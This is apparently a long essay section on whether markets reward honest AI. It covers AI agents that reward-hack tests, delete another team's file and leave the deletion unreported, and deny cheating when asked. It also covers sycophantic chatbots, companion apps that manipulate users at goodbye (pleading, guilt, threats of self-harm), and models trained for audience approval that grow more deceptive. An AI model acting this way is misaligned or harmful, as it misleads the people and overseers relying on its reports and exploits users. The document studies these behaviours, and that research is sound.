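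This feedback can give the same economy two stable outcomes. In Pinter's illustration, agents divert either about 3% of capacity, with a 14% chance of a common loss, or about 87% of capacity, with a loss almost certain. A third equilibrium, at 35%, is unstable. If agents expect slightly more diversion than that, their choices move the economy towards the bad outcome, and if they expect slightly less, towards the good one. The illustration is extreme, since the loss destroys 99% of output.

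There is experimental evidence that cheating can also sustain itself when agents copy one another and have no common loss to worry about. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents could see their teammates' work. When the shared record was empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, but among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as having failed review. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A firm that runs a team of agents therefore has its own reason to remove cheats from the shared record as well as reject them.

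#### Too much AI and too little checking?

In Pinter's basic model, firms install too much AI capacity when agents divert some of it and the feedback from risk is not too strong. Each investor ignores its effect on wages and on the common risk. When every firm expands, wages rise and useful work becomes less attractive to the agents. In one numerical example, the last unit of capacity costs society 0.200 but brings a benefit of 0.141, and the best level of capacity is 14% below the market level.

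The result can reverse when there are two industries. Suppose device makers install more AI and produce more devices. Software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, so software agents return some of their capacity to useful work. If this outweighs any extra capacity that the device makers' agents divert, society gains when device makers install more AI than they would under market incentives alone. In Pinter's example, a small charge on AI capacity improves welfare in one industry and reduces it in the other, so a regulator would need to know which effect to expect in each industry.

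Owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for a coding agent to get credit for faulty code. When all firms check more, wages rise and undo part of the benefit, but no owner takes this into account. Firms would therefore buy too much verification if they shared no common risk. If they do share one, more verification also makes a loss less likely, but this gain may or may not outweigh the wage effect. Pinter finds a clearer case for moving a little money from new capacity to verification, which reduces diversion and leaves useful output roughly unchanged.

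The size of all these effects is unknown, because Pinter's parameter values came from AI models. Four models were asked three times each, and their central answers implied that agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, with only one equilibrium. But the low diversion was largely built into the inputs, because most of the answers started from an estimate of how much agents would divert without a common risk. Two of the scenarios the models supplied implied that the probability of a common loss was about 68% and 83%, respectively.

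Pinter's firms also cannot choose their AI supplier. The paper lists switching to a model that diverts less as another possible source of discipline, and tests of real models suggest that a firm would have a lot to gain by switching.

### How often do agents cheat?

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan began publishing safety test results for leading models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by averaging the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The table gives some of Gray Swan's results for 20 models. Open-weight models are ones that anyone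 can download and run.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | Various | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
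| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures are too rough for small differences near the top to mean much. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them. Neither problem could plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%.

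An earlier study by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a much narrower range. AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs for each model. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates are not directly comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks were different. But the narrower range is less surprising because the same two companies hold the top seven places in Gray Swan's ranking.

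The results partly support the prediction that markets supply properties whose absence hurts the deployer. The best agents rarely cheat, and the cheating rate of Anthropic's models fell from 14.1% for Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. Yet cheating rates differ almost eightyfold among models on sale at the same time, even though every deployer should want an agent that doesn't cheat.

### Why do models that cheat still sell?

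Buyers may not know that a model cheats. Most public safety data come from developers, as Faisal points out, and successful cheating looks like good work. In Kouremetis's study, models passed 41.5% of tasks on average under ordinary instructions but solved only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' results as much as fivefold. A deployer that chose a model by its pass rate could therefore pay extra for cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that the problem may grow if more capable models find new ways to cheat.

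Checking the work afterwards is also hard. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, notes that human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting reward hacking, and proposes planting known shortcuts in tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. Asking the agent isn't reliable either, since most of the models in AISI's study would not admit to cheating, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. For many deployers, then, honest work by an agent is close to a credence good.

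A model that cheats can keep its customers because its quality is hidden from them, but this doesn't explain why other models cheat so little. If buyers could not tell the difference at all, no developer would earn more by training against cheating. Some buyers may run their own tests, and a developer that uses its own agents is harmed directly when they cheat. Developers may also differ in how well they can prevent cheating. AISI concluded that cheating depends heavily on training methods, including alignment training, and not only on how capable a model is.

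Price could matter as well. Suppose one agent costs $1 a run and cheats 63% of the time, while another costs $5 and cheats 1% of the time. If an automatic check costs 10 cents and catches every cheat, the deployer can rerun the failures and pay about $3 per honest result with the cheap agent and $5 with the expensive one. If an employee has to check each result for $10, an honest result costs about $30 with the cheap agent and $15 with the expensive one. A model that often cheats can therefore be a sensible purchase, but only for work that is easy to check.

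The open-weight models partly fit this explanation, since a deployer can run them without paying the developer for access. Under Tsoy's model, their developers may also have less reason to invest in safety training, because a developer that collects no fee captures none of what that training saves the deployers. But Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, both closed models, cheated more than any of the open-weight ones.

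Some buyers may not care much, because most failures do them little harm. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. About 41% describe no real damage, another 38% describe a loss the user could recover from, and 3.4% describe severe harm. The complaints are unverified and come from people who noticed something wrong, so they leave out cheating that went unnoticed. Only 6% concern reward hacking, compared with 17% for destructive actions such as deleting files, which are harder to overlook.

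Buyers may also care more about other properties than about cheating. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's tests of resistance to hijacking. A bank whose agent reads messages from strangers might reasonably choose one of them despite its higher rate of cheating. A software company whose agent works only on the company's own code might prefer a model that cheats less.

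Hidden quality is the best-supported of these explanations because several studies show how hard cheating is to detect. The case for price or indifference rests mostly on what a sensible buyer might do. Gray Swan's published scores make it possible to test the hidden-quality explanation. If buyers' ignorance was the main obstacle, models with high rates should now improve or lose customers, especially where work is expensive to check. If well-informed buyers whose work is expensive to check keep buying those models, indifference becomes the more likely explanation.

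## Do users reward honest AI systems?

A deployer that suspects its coding agent of cheating can at least run hidden tests on the code, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to accept a job offer has no such test. If they knew enough to judge the answer, they would often not need to ask. Users can easily check some answers that are hard to produce, such as directions to a station or a spreadsheet formula, and a chatbot that gets these wrong soon annoys them. But a person who takes the job never finds out how the other choice would have gone, so honest advice of this kind is a credence good, meaning one whose quality buyers can't judge even after using it.

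A chatbot's answers could be easier to check if they came with sources and a clear statement of what is uncertain. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) examined eleven benchmarks and found none that scores whether an answer helps the user verify it. They also tested a prompt asking three leading models to provide this help. The prompt raised one model's answers to the top of the scale but made no difference to another's, so a deployer can't count on adding this help later.

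The best-measured form of the problem is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In 2026, several teams varied how much a chatbot sided with people and asked them which version they preferred. Their results seem to conflict.

### Evidence that users like flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 leading models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When members of a Reddit forum had agreed that the writer of a post was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

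In the most realistic of the team's three experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. Those who received endorsement rated themselves 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship, and they thought better of the chatbot. Across all three experiments, which had 2,405 participants, people rated flattering answers 9% to 15% higher for quality and were about 13% more inclined to return to the same adviser. Many did not recognise the flattery and described the flattering chatbot as objective, fair or honest.

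The flattery also left the other person in the conflict worse off. When participants wrote to that person, 75% of those who had met with disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. Some of the benefit of honest advice therefore goes to third parties, and even a user who could recognise such advice might pay too little for it.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots and chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. One chatbot affirmed the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. The affirming chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of people, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they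 were no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

This could be a taste rather than a mistake, since people value feeling understood. But users also seem slow to notice any drawback, even with repeated use. In a three-week study of 1,364 people by the same team, participants had twelve conversations with either an affirming chatbot or a neutral one. Those with the affirming chatbot consistently rated theirs as more helpful, and they felt more understood by it as the weeks passed. Meanwhile, they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70.

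### Evidence that extra flattery gains nothing

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied decisions, most with money at stake. About 1,500 people each faced ten of 30 decisions, such as how much to invest in a share fund or give to a stranger, and began by stating which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions alone and others after talking to either a chatbot that resembled ChatGPT or the same chatbot with an added instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning.

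The ChatGPT-like version was already sycophantic, since 62% of its arguments supported the user's leaning. The added instruction increased this to 77%. On five-point scales, users rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, a gap that could be due to chance. These differences are tiny, so it is safer to conclude that users did not prefer the extra flattery than that they penalized it.

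After talking to the ordinary version, people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone, and they made smaller errors on questions with a right answer. With the more sycophantic version, almost all of this convergence disappeared. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect a chatbot to take their side and correct for it. In support of this, people who used AI at least weekly converged more than those who rarely used it. But users can correct only for a slant whose size they know, and they may never learn of a fact that the chatbot left out.

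Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies to see whether the market was becoming more or less sycophantic. On average, every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Sycophancy has shown no upward trend since 2024, and they conclude that competition isn't making it worse. It has shown no significant downward trend either, although models improved greatly at mathematics and programming over the same period.

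The studies so far compare flattery with something less flattering, but they use different baselines. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of one model: the default, a less flattering "objective" persona told to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful, and two personas that were more sycophantic than the default, to different degrees. In one experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions.

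Participants rated the objective persona lower than the default on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the default. In separate tests, a scripted user kept pushing for a different answer, and the objective persona ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the default and 9% for the most sycophantic persona. Without this pressure, all four personas did about equally well on a test of general knowledge. Participants did not see these results, so they did not knowingly rate a less reliable chatbot higher.

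### What each study compared

| Study | More agreeable version | Alternative | What participants discussed | Did they prefer the more agreeable version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorses the user's actions | Disapproves of them | A real or imagined conflict | Yes |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Affirms the user's views | Neutral or challenging | A personal problem | Yes |
| Naveed and Fain | Default model | Objective persona | Policy questions | Yes |
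| Naveed and Fain | Sycophantic personas | Default model | Policy questions | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | ChatGPT-like, with extra encouragement | ChatGPT-like | Mostly paid decisions | No, slightly the reverse |

The results are consistent with a single curve, in which approval rises as a chatbot goes from disapproving to ordinary, then levels off or dips slightly. Cheng and colleagues measured the rising part, because their alternative was an openly disapproving chatbot. They had no neutral version, and they found that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues had a neutral version, but ordinary models lean so far towards the user that the researchers needed a second processing step to remove affirming language from its replies, so it was probably more neutral than most chatbots on the market.

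The stakes also differed, which could explain part of the disagreement. Someone with money at stake has a reason to want accurate advice, while someone upset about a quarrel may want comfort. But participants in Naveed and Fain's study could not earn money by being right about the four-day week, and they did not reward extra flattery either. The choice of baseline therefore probably matters more than the stakes, although with only about 50 people per persona, the study could have missed a small preference for flattery.

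If people disliked the objective persona because of its manner, a developer could make it more tactful and keep the accuracy without losing approval. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether manner was the reason, because their instructions changed tone and agreement together. The other experiments suggest that tone doesn't fully explain people's reactions. Ibrahim and colleagues gave their three chatbots identical instructions on tone, and Cheng and colleagues found that a warmer, more human style did not significantly raise ratings of quality or people's wish to return.

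A developer that makes its model less sycophantic than rival models probably loses some approval, even if its users get better advice. If approval drives sales, the developer loses sales too, so its capture share for that improvement is negative. It also gains nothing by making its model more flattering than rival models. These incentives would keep sycophancy roughly where it is, which matches the flat trend across models.

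### Why answers drift towards what users believe

*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) presents a theory in which a company might make its model sycophantic even if users did not reward agreement. The company advertises how well the model does on, say, graduate mathematics. A user with a question about taxes or repairs doesn't know whether the model is equally reliable on those subjects, and judges this partly from the answer. The company wants the model to look as reliable as advertised.

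A model can look reliable without agreeing with the user. Suppose a user expects a repair to cost $500. A precise model relies mostly on its own evidence, so its estimates are often far from $500. A less precise model should stay closer to $500, so to pass for the precise one it has to exaggerate how far its estimate is from that figure. In one of Cheng and Reshidi's examples, the precise model puts 97% of the weight on its own evidence and the less precise model puts 30%. If nobody checks the answers, the less precise model looks best if it reports about $680 when its honest estimate is $600. If users check a random quarter of answers, it looks best if it reports about $619.

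Users may instead accept an answer that matches their expectations and look more closely at one that surprises them. Every check tends to hurt the less reliable model, because its answers usually land further from the truth. Staying close to what the user expects avoids some of the checks. When the advertised model is almost perfect, the company's problem reduces to finding the answer with the smallest value of

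chance of a check × expected squared error

Suppose the honest estimate is $600, with a standard deviation of $75. The user expects $500 and checks 20% of answers that match that figure. The checking rate rises by 3 percentage points for every $10 between the answer and $500.

| Answer | Chance of a check | Expected squared error | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| $600 (honest) | 50% | 5,625 | 2,813 |
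| $580 | 44% | 6,025 | 2,651 |
| $560 | 38% | 7,225 | 2,746 |
| $500 | 20% | 15,625 | 3,125 |

The company's best answer is about $580. Moving slightly towards the user's expectation avoids many checks and adds little error, but moving all the way to $500 would make any check too damaging. If the honest estimate were still $600 but the user expected $700, the company's best answer would be about $620.

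Cheng and Reshidi assume this pattern of checking without measuring it. They also assume that the company chooses in advance how its model reports its conclusions, though training a model to keep users might have a similar effect without anyone planning it. The theory helps explain why sycophancy varies by topic. Çelebi and colleagues, whom Cheng and Reshidi cite, found that models give in to a self-declared expert's wrong answer more often on international law than on elementary mathematics.

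The flat trend since 2024 neither confirms nor refutes the theory. The theory predicts that sycophancy becomes more common as advertised reliability rises, but disappears as reliability on the user's own topic approaches the advertised level, and both kinds of reliability have probably risen. If the theory is right, removing rewards for agreement from training would not remove the incentive for sycophancy, and checking every answer equally often would not produce honesty either, because the AI would then exaggerate.

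### What preference data teach

Developers often train models on preference data, in which people compare answers and pick the better one. A common explanation for sycophancy is that people pick the answer that agrees with them. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) at Meta, which trains its own models, tested this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by scoring how far the answers in three datasets agreed with the user.

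In three datasets, people preferred the more agreeable answer by margins of only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Both answers were equally agreeable in most comparisons in two of the datasets and in a plurality in the other. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

There were important exceptions. On Chatbot Arena, a website where members of the public compare models' answers, voters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points when the user had made an unsound claim about a moral or personal matter. In Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries, annotators preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims by 2.3 points. What a model learns therefore depends on whom the developer asks and what it asks them to judge. A Chatbot Arena voter may simply pick the answer they like, much as a ChatGPT user gives a thumbs-up.

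Training on preferences can still make a model noticeably more sycophantic. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model on preferences that people around the world had expressed two years earlier, then invited back 530 of those people from 52 countries to compare it with other versions without knowing which was which. Participants preferred the trained model to the original, and it was also more sycophantic, wordier and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. Because these traits changed together, the result does not show how much of the preference was for sycophancy. Adapting the model to each person's past choices added little, so most of what participants rewarded was common to many of them.

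Training criteria and personalisation can also make models agree with users when they shouldn't. Developers use AI judges with written criteria to grade answers during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values such as empathy and supportiveness because they might lead a judge to favour agreement. A small model trained on criteria that stressed these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained on criteria that played them down. Personalisation had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, without any further training.

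### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

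Before the update's release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and a trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI chose to launch the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' impressions.

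By Sunday 27 April, early usage and feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and started restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first and shorter account, said the company had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. OpenAI later said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials went well.

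The quick reversal suggests that flattery far above the ordinary level can be bad for business. The trial seems to suggest the opposite, but the update combined several changes, so users may have liked something else about it. The flattery was also blatant enough for people to notice. A model that agreed with them only slightly too often might earn the same good ratings without an outcry.

Long-term satisfaction is a better target than a thumbs-up, but the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that it can still differ from what is good for the user.

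### When the user is not the customer

ChatGPT users can cancel a subscription or switch to a rival, but a furniture retailer chooses the chatbot its customers use and judges it largely by sales. A customer who buys an unnecessary warranty on the chatbot's advice may leave happy, so the chatbot does well on both satisfaction and sales. The retailer pays the developer, who has little reason to make the chatbot more honest than the retailer wants.

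In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) tested markets of this kind with people and language models as experts and customers. Each customer is equally likely to have a big problem or a small one, and solving either is worth 10. An expensive treatment costs the expert 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small problem. Only the expert knows which problem the customer has.

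If experts always choose the right treatment, providing it costs them 4 on average, so each visit produces an average gain of 6. A selfish expert nobody can check always provides the cheap treatment, and the average gain falls to 3. In theory, competition then drives the price down to 3, which leaves the customer with an average of 2 and the expert with 1. With honest treatment and a price of 7, each would get an average of 3. But the customer can't tell an honest expert from a selfish one, so an expert can promise honest treatment, charge 7 and provide the cheap treatment anyway.

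Human experts did better than this theory predicts, because some were honest and customers trusted them. When language models played both roles, the experts consistently tried to cheat. When people were the customers, language-model experts earned substantially more than human experts did, but customers did worse and the combined gain to both sides was generally smaller. A firm could therefore profit by replacing honest staff with a chatbot, even though the firm and its customers would be worse off in total.

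The results improved when human experts could hand their decisions to a language model, choose its goal and show that goal to customers. Many told it to maximise the total gain instead of their own profit, and they took business from selfish experts. The improvement disappeared when customers could not see the goal. Sellers can therefore profit from honesty if customers can verify it. Outside the laboratory, verification may require enforced disclosure rules. A retailer would gain little by merely announcing that its chatbot was honest, because a dishonest rival could announce the same thing.

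## Do markets punish AI systems that manipulate?

A customer tells a furniture seller's chatbot that the bookshelf is for her late father's books. The chatbot asks how she would feel if the shelf broke and she had turned down the warranty. The question uses her grief to sell her a warranty that she needs no more than any other customer does, even though nothing in it is false.

A system is dishonest when it leads people to believe something untrue. It manipulates people when it gets them to act by exploiting an emotion, a habit or a weakness instead of giving them a good reason. Manipulation often involves lies, but a system can also manipulate people with true statements, so the bookshelf question would pass a test that only checks facts.

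Customers can punish a manipulative product by leaving it, but only if they recognise the pressure, mind it enough to leave and have a better alternative. Where these conditions hold, markets might punish manipulation more effectively than flattery, because people tend to resent pressure but enjoy flattery.

### How manipulation pays

Suppose a companion app, which offers a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, earns its money from advertising. One night its chatbot talks a user into staying ten minutes longer than she meant to. The app earns 5 cents after the cost of running the model, the advertiser breaks even, and the user loses sleep worth 25 cents to her. Letting her go would have produced a net gain of 20 cents but cost the app 5 cents, so the app's capture share for doing so is −5/20, or −0.25.

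Under a flat subscription, an extra ten minutes of conversation uses computing power and brings in no revenue. Keeping users talking is then profitable only if it makes them slower to cancel. A cap on free messages can make longer conversations profitable, because users who reach it may pay for more. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed a woman whose AI boyfriend would angrily block her when they argued. Winning him back used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more.

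A retailer that profits from unnecessary warranties has the same problem with sales that the companion app has with time.

### Goodbyes in six companion apps

Companion apps offer a good test because users often announce that they are leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. They had a language model play the user 200 times on each app, chatting for four exchanges and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply was manipulative.

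| App | Showed advertisements? | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | 59.0% |
| Talkie | Yes | 57.0% |
| Replika | No | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | No | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | 0% |

The study's 37% figure is the average for the first five apps. Flourish, a wellness app, is a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. Its clean record shows that a companion app can let users leave without manipulating them, but its legal form may not be the reason. Flourish was also the only app that sold no premium extras and the only one built around mental health.

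Advertising fits the pattern only loosely. The two apps with the highest rates carried advertisements, but so did Chai, which had the lowest rate of the five. With so few apps, the differences could easily come from the underlying models or from the characters the researchers happened to talk to.

The chatbots most often suggested that the user was leaving too soon (34% of the manipulative replies). They also implied that leaving would hurt them (21%), demanded an answer (20%) or hinted at something the user would miss (16%). In 13% of the replies, the chatbot acted as if the user could not leave without its permission, for instance by describing itself grabbing the user's arm.

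These replies can only affect people who say goodbye. In records from Flourish and an earlier experiment, about 12% of conversations contained a farewell. If the same is true of the commercial apps, roughly one conversation in 23 includes a manipulative reply to a farewell. Farewells were more common in longer conversations, so these replies mostly reach people who already use the apps heavily.

### What the tactics gain and what they cost

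De Freitas and colleagues then ran three experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In the last experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies from an invented app, and rated the app on scales from 0 to 100. The table combines results from these two experiments.

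| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intent to quit the app | Intent to criticise it to others | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 46 | 35 | 17 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 43 | 36 | 17 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 48 | 39 | 16 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60 | 52 | 20 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 70 | 62 | 31 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 | 67 | 37 |

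The study's claim that manipulation raises engagement by up to 14 times comes from the reply about "one more thing". The multiple is large because so few people wrote anything after a friendly farewell. In absolute terms, the reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds and about three messages. Some of those messages were unavoidable, since people had to ask to hear the one more thing.

People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. In a separate experiment with 1,160 people, those whose chatbot mentioned "one more thing" as they left were more curious than those who got a neutral farewell, but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing. The tactic worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen, so it doesn't depend on a bond with the chatbot. The cruder replies worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. In a sample of people who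 kept writing after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they were leaving, and many of them apologised to the chatbot or reassured it.

The harm to the company depends heavily on the tactic. The two most aggressive replies made people much more inclined to quit, criticise the app and think someone should sue the company. They also raised a separate rating of the company's legal liability from 58 to about 76. The "one more thing" reply brought by far the most engagement and did not measurably worsen any of these ratings.

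Participants rated all five replies, including the one about "one more thing", as more manipulative than the neutral reply. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that subtle tactics escape punishment because they go unnoticed, but many people evidently noticed and didn't mind enough to leave. If so, telling users about the tactic would do less good than if they had missed it.

The comparison may understate how much the milder tactics put users off. The neutral reply in the last experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which participants could have disliked in itself. They also judged a single exchange in an app they had never used, and a tactic that seems harmless once may become irritating with repetition.

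If companies had tuned these replies for profit, we would expect the apps to rely on the "one more thing" tactic and avoid replies that describe grabbing the user's arm. The audit found nearly as many arm-grabbing replies as "one more thing" replies, which looks less like a deliberate strategy than like chatbots imitating the clingy characters of romantic fiction. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the behaviour came from training, from the companies' instructions or by accident. In any of these cases, a company can profit from the behaviour and has little reason to look for it.

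### Companions over months

A September 2026 study by Chen and Hiniker covers the longer-term use that short experiments leave out. They interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, some for more than a year. Some used companion apps and others used general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Thirteen of the 16 also shared parts of their chats.

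The companions ended nearly every turn with a question, asked for reassurance that the user loved them and pushed for more commitment. One woman who planned to delete her app after an exam said the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. Another, on a trip to see her boyfriend, received notifications asking why she was with a person and not the chatbot. When a third tried to leave a possessive companion on Character.AI, it threatened to kill itself.

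Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to keep users. Their interviews are better evidence of what users experienced than of what companies designed. The companion that threatened suicide, for example, was a character another user had based on a mentally ill figure from a book. The sample is also small, and several participants had already posted about their relationships online.

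The interviews do help explain why people put up with pressure. Several participants valued the relationship highly, and one thought the $40 he paid was worth it for his mental health. A person who leaves a clingy companion loses the memories and habits built up with it, which a rival app can't offer on the first day. This makes leaving much harder than it was for the strangers who talked to Jessie.

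### Training on an audience's approval

Ordinary competition for approval can also lead to manipulation. El and Zou retrained small models to please a simulated audience, and the models became more deceptive in most tests across sales pitches, social media posts and election messages. With election messages, the retrained Llama model won 55% of contests against its earlier version, while the share of messages containing disinformation rose from 5.1% to 6.4%.

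The election messages also became more populist, which is closer to manipulation than to lying. In one example, the message before retraining praised a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, and the message after retraining accused the other side of an "assault" on it. That claim can't be fact-checked, but it makes the reader feel threatened. El and Zou acknowledge that populism can express what people really think, so the rise is only a rough sign of manipulation.

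A language model played the audience of 20 people with different biographies. El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second audience, described to the model only by traits such as age, education and income. The table shows the average change in each behaviour, relative to its original rate, across the two models and two training methods.

| Behaviour | Audience with biographies | Audience with demographic traits |
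|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | +29% | +18% |
| Populism in elections | +10% | +19% |
| Disinformation in elections | +25% | 0% |
| Disinformation on social media | +71% | +9% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | +22% | −6% |

On average, the retrained models won at least as many contests with the second audience as with the first. So they could become more persuasive without producing much more disinformation, but whether they did depended on which audience they were trained to please. Misrepresentation and populism increased more consistently across the two audiences.

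A simulated audience can show whether market pressure encourages or discourages manipulation. Training that rewarded models only for winning over the audience made several kinds of deception more common. The retrained models' sales pitches also won over real people, so the gain in appeal wasn't limited to the simulation.

El and Zou's experiment with simulated customers can't show how strongly a real market would punish manipulation. One sales pitch from a retrained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A simulated customer never receives the case, so it can't return it, leave a bad review or avoid the seller next time. El and Zou note that real users could draw on outside knowledge and punish invented claims. Buyers of a watch case would probably do so eventually, but voters rarely find out which message misled them.

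Developers can refuse to let customers retrain their models for some purposes. When El and Zou tried to retrain an OpenAI model through the company's own service, OpenAI's system rejected the job because it involved elections. They found no comparable restriction on training models to sell things or attract attention.

### When rivals protect the user

Competition can also work in the user's favour. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* that users can get advice about as good as a perfectly aligned chatbot would give, even if every company has its own agenda. This holds if some mix, with positive weights, of what the companies want from a user matches what that user wants.

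Suppose two drug companies each offer doctors a chatbot that advises on prescriptions. Both companies want patients to recover, and each also wants doctors to prescribe its own drug. Every patient gets one of the two drugs, so one company's sale is the other's lost sale. When the companies' aims are added together, the sales motives cancel and leave only the patient's recovery, which the doctor also wants.

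The proof is by contradiction. If a doctor were getting worse advice than either company could give, either company could win her over by offering the best advice. Once the market has settled, neither company would gain by doing so, which means that better advice wouldn't serve the two companies' aims added together. But those aims add up to the doctor's own, so better advice wouldn't serve her either, which contradicts the assumption that her current advice is worse.

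This works when companies can offer each user a different model. If every user must get the same model, a company may withhold useful information from all its users to keep it from some of them. Collina and colleagues construct a market in which both companies do this and users learn nothing useful.

The condition is hard to meet. If the drug companies cared only about sales, their combined aims would favor prescribing some drug, with no preference for the right one. Companies whose companion apps earn money from users' time fail the condition for a different reason. They all want longer conversations, so combining their aims doesn't cancel the motive to keep users talking.

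One app whose aims match the user's would satisfy the condition, and Flourish may be such an app for some people. But the theory also assumes that users find the provider that is best for them and use it as well as possible. Manipulation can undermine both. People who read the "one more thing" reply thought it was manipulative but were no more inclined to quit. Personalisation, which the theory relies on, can also make leaving harder. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said she grew fonder of her companion the more it adapted to her.

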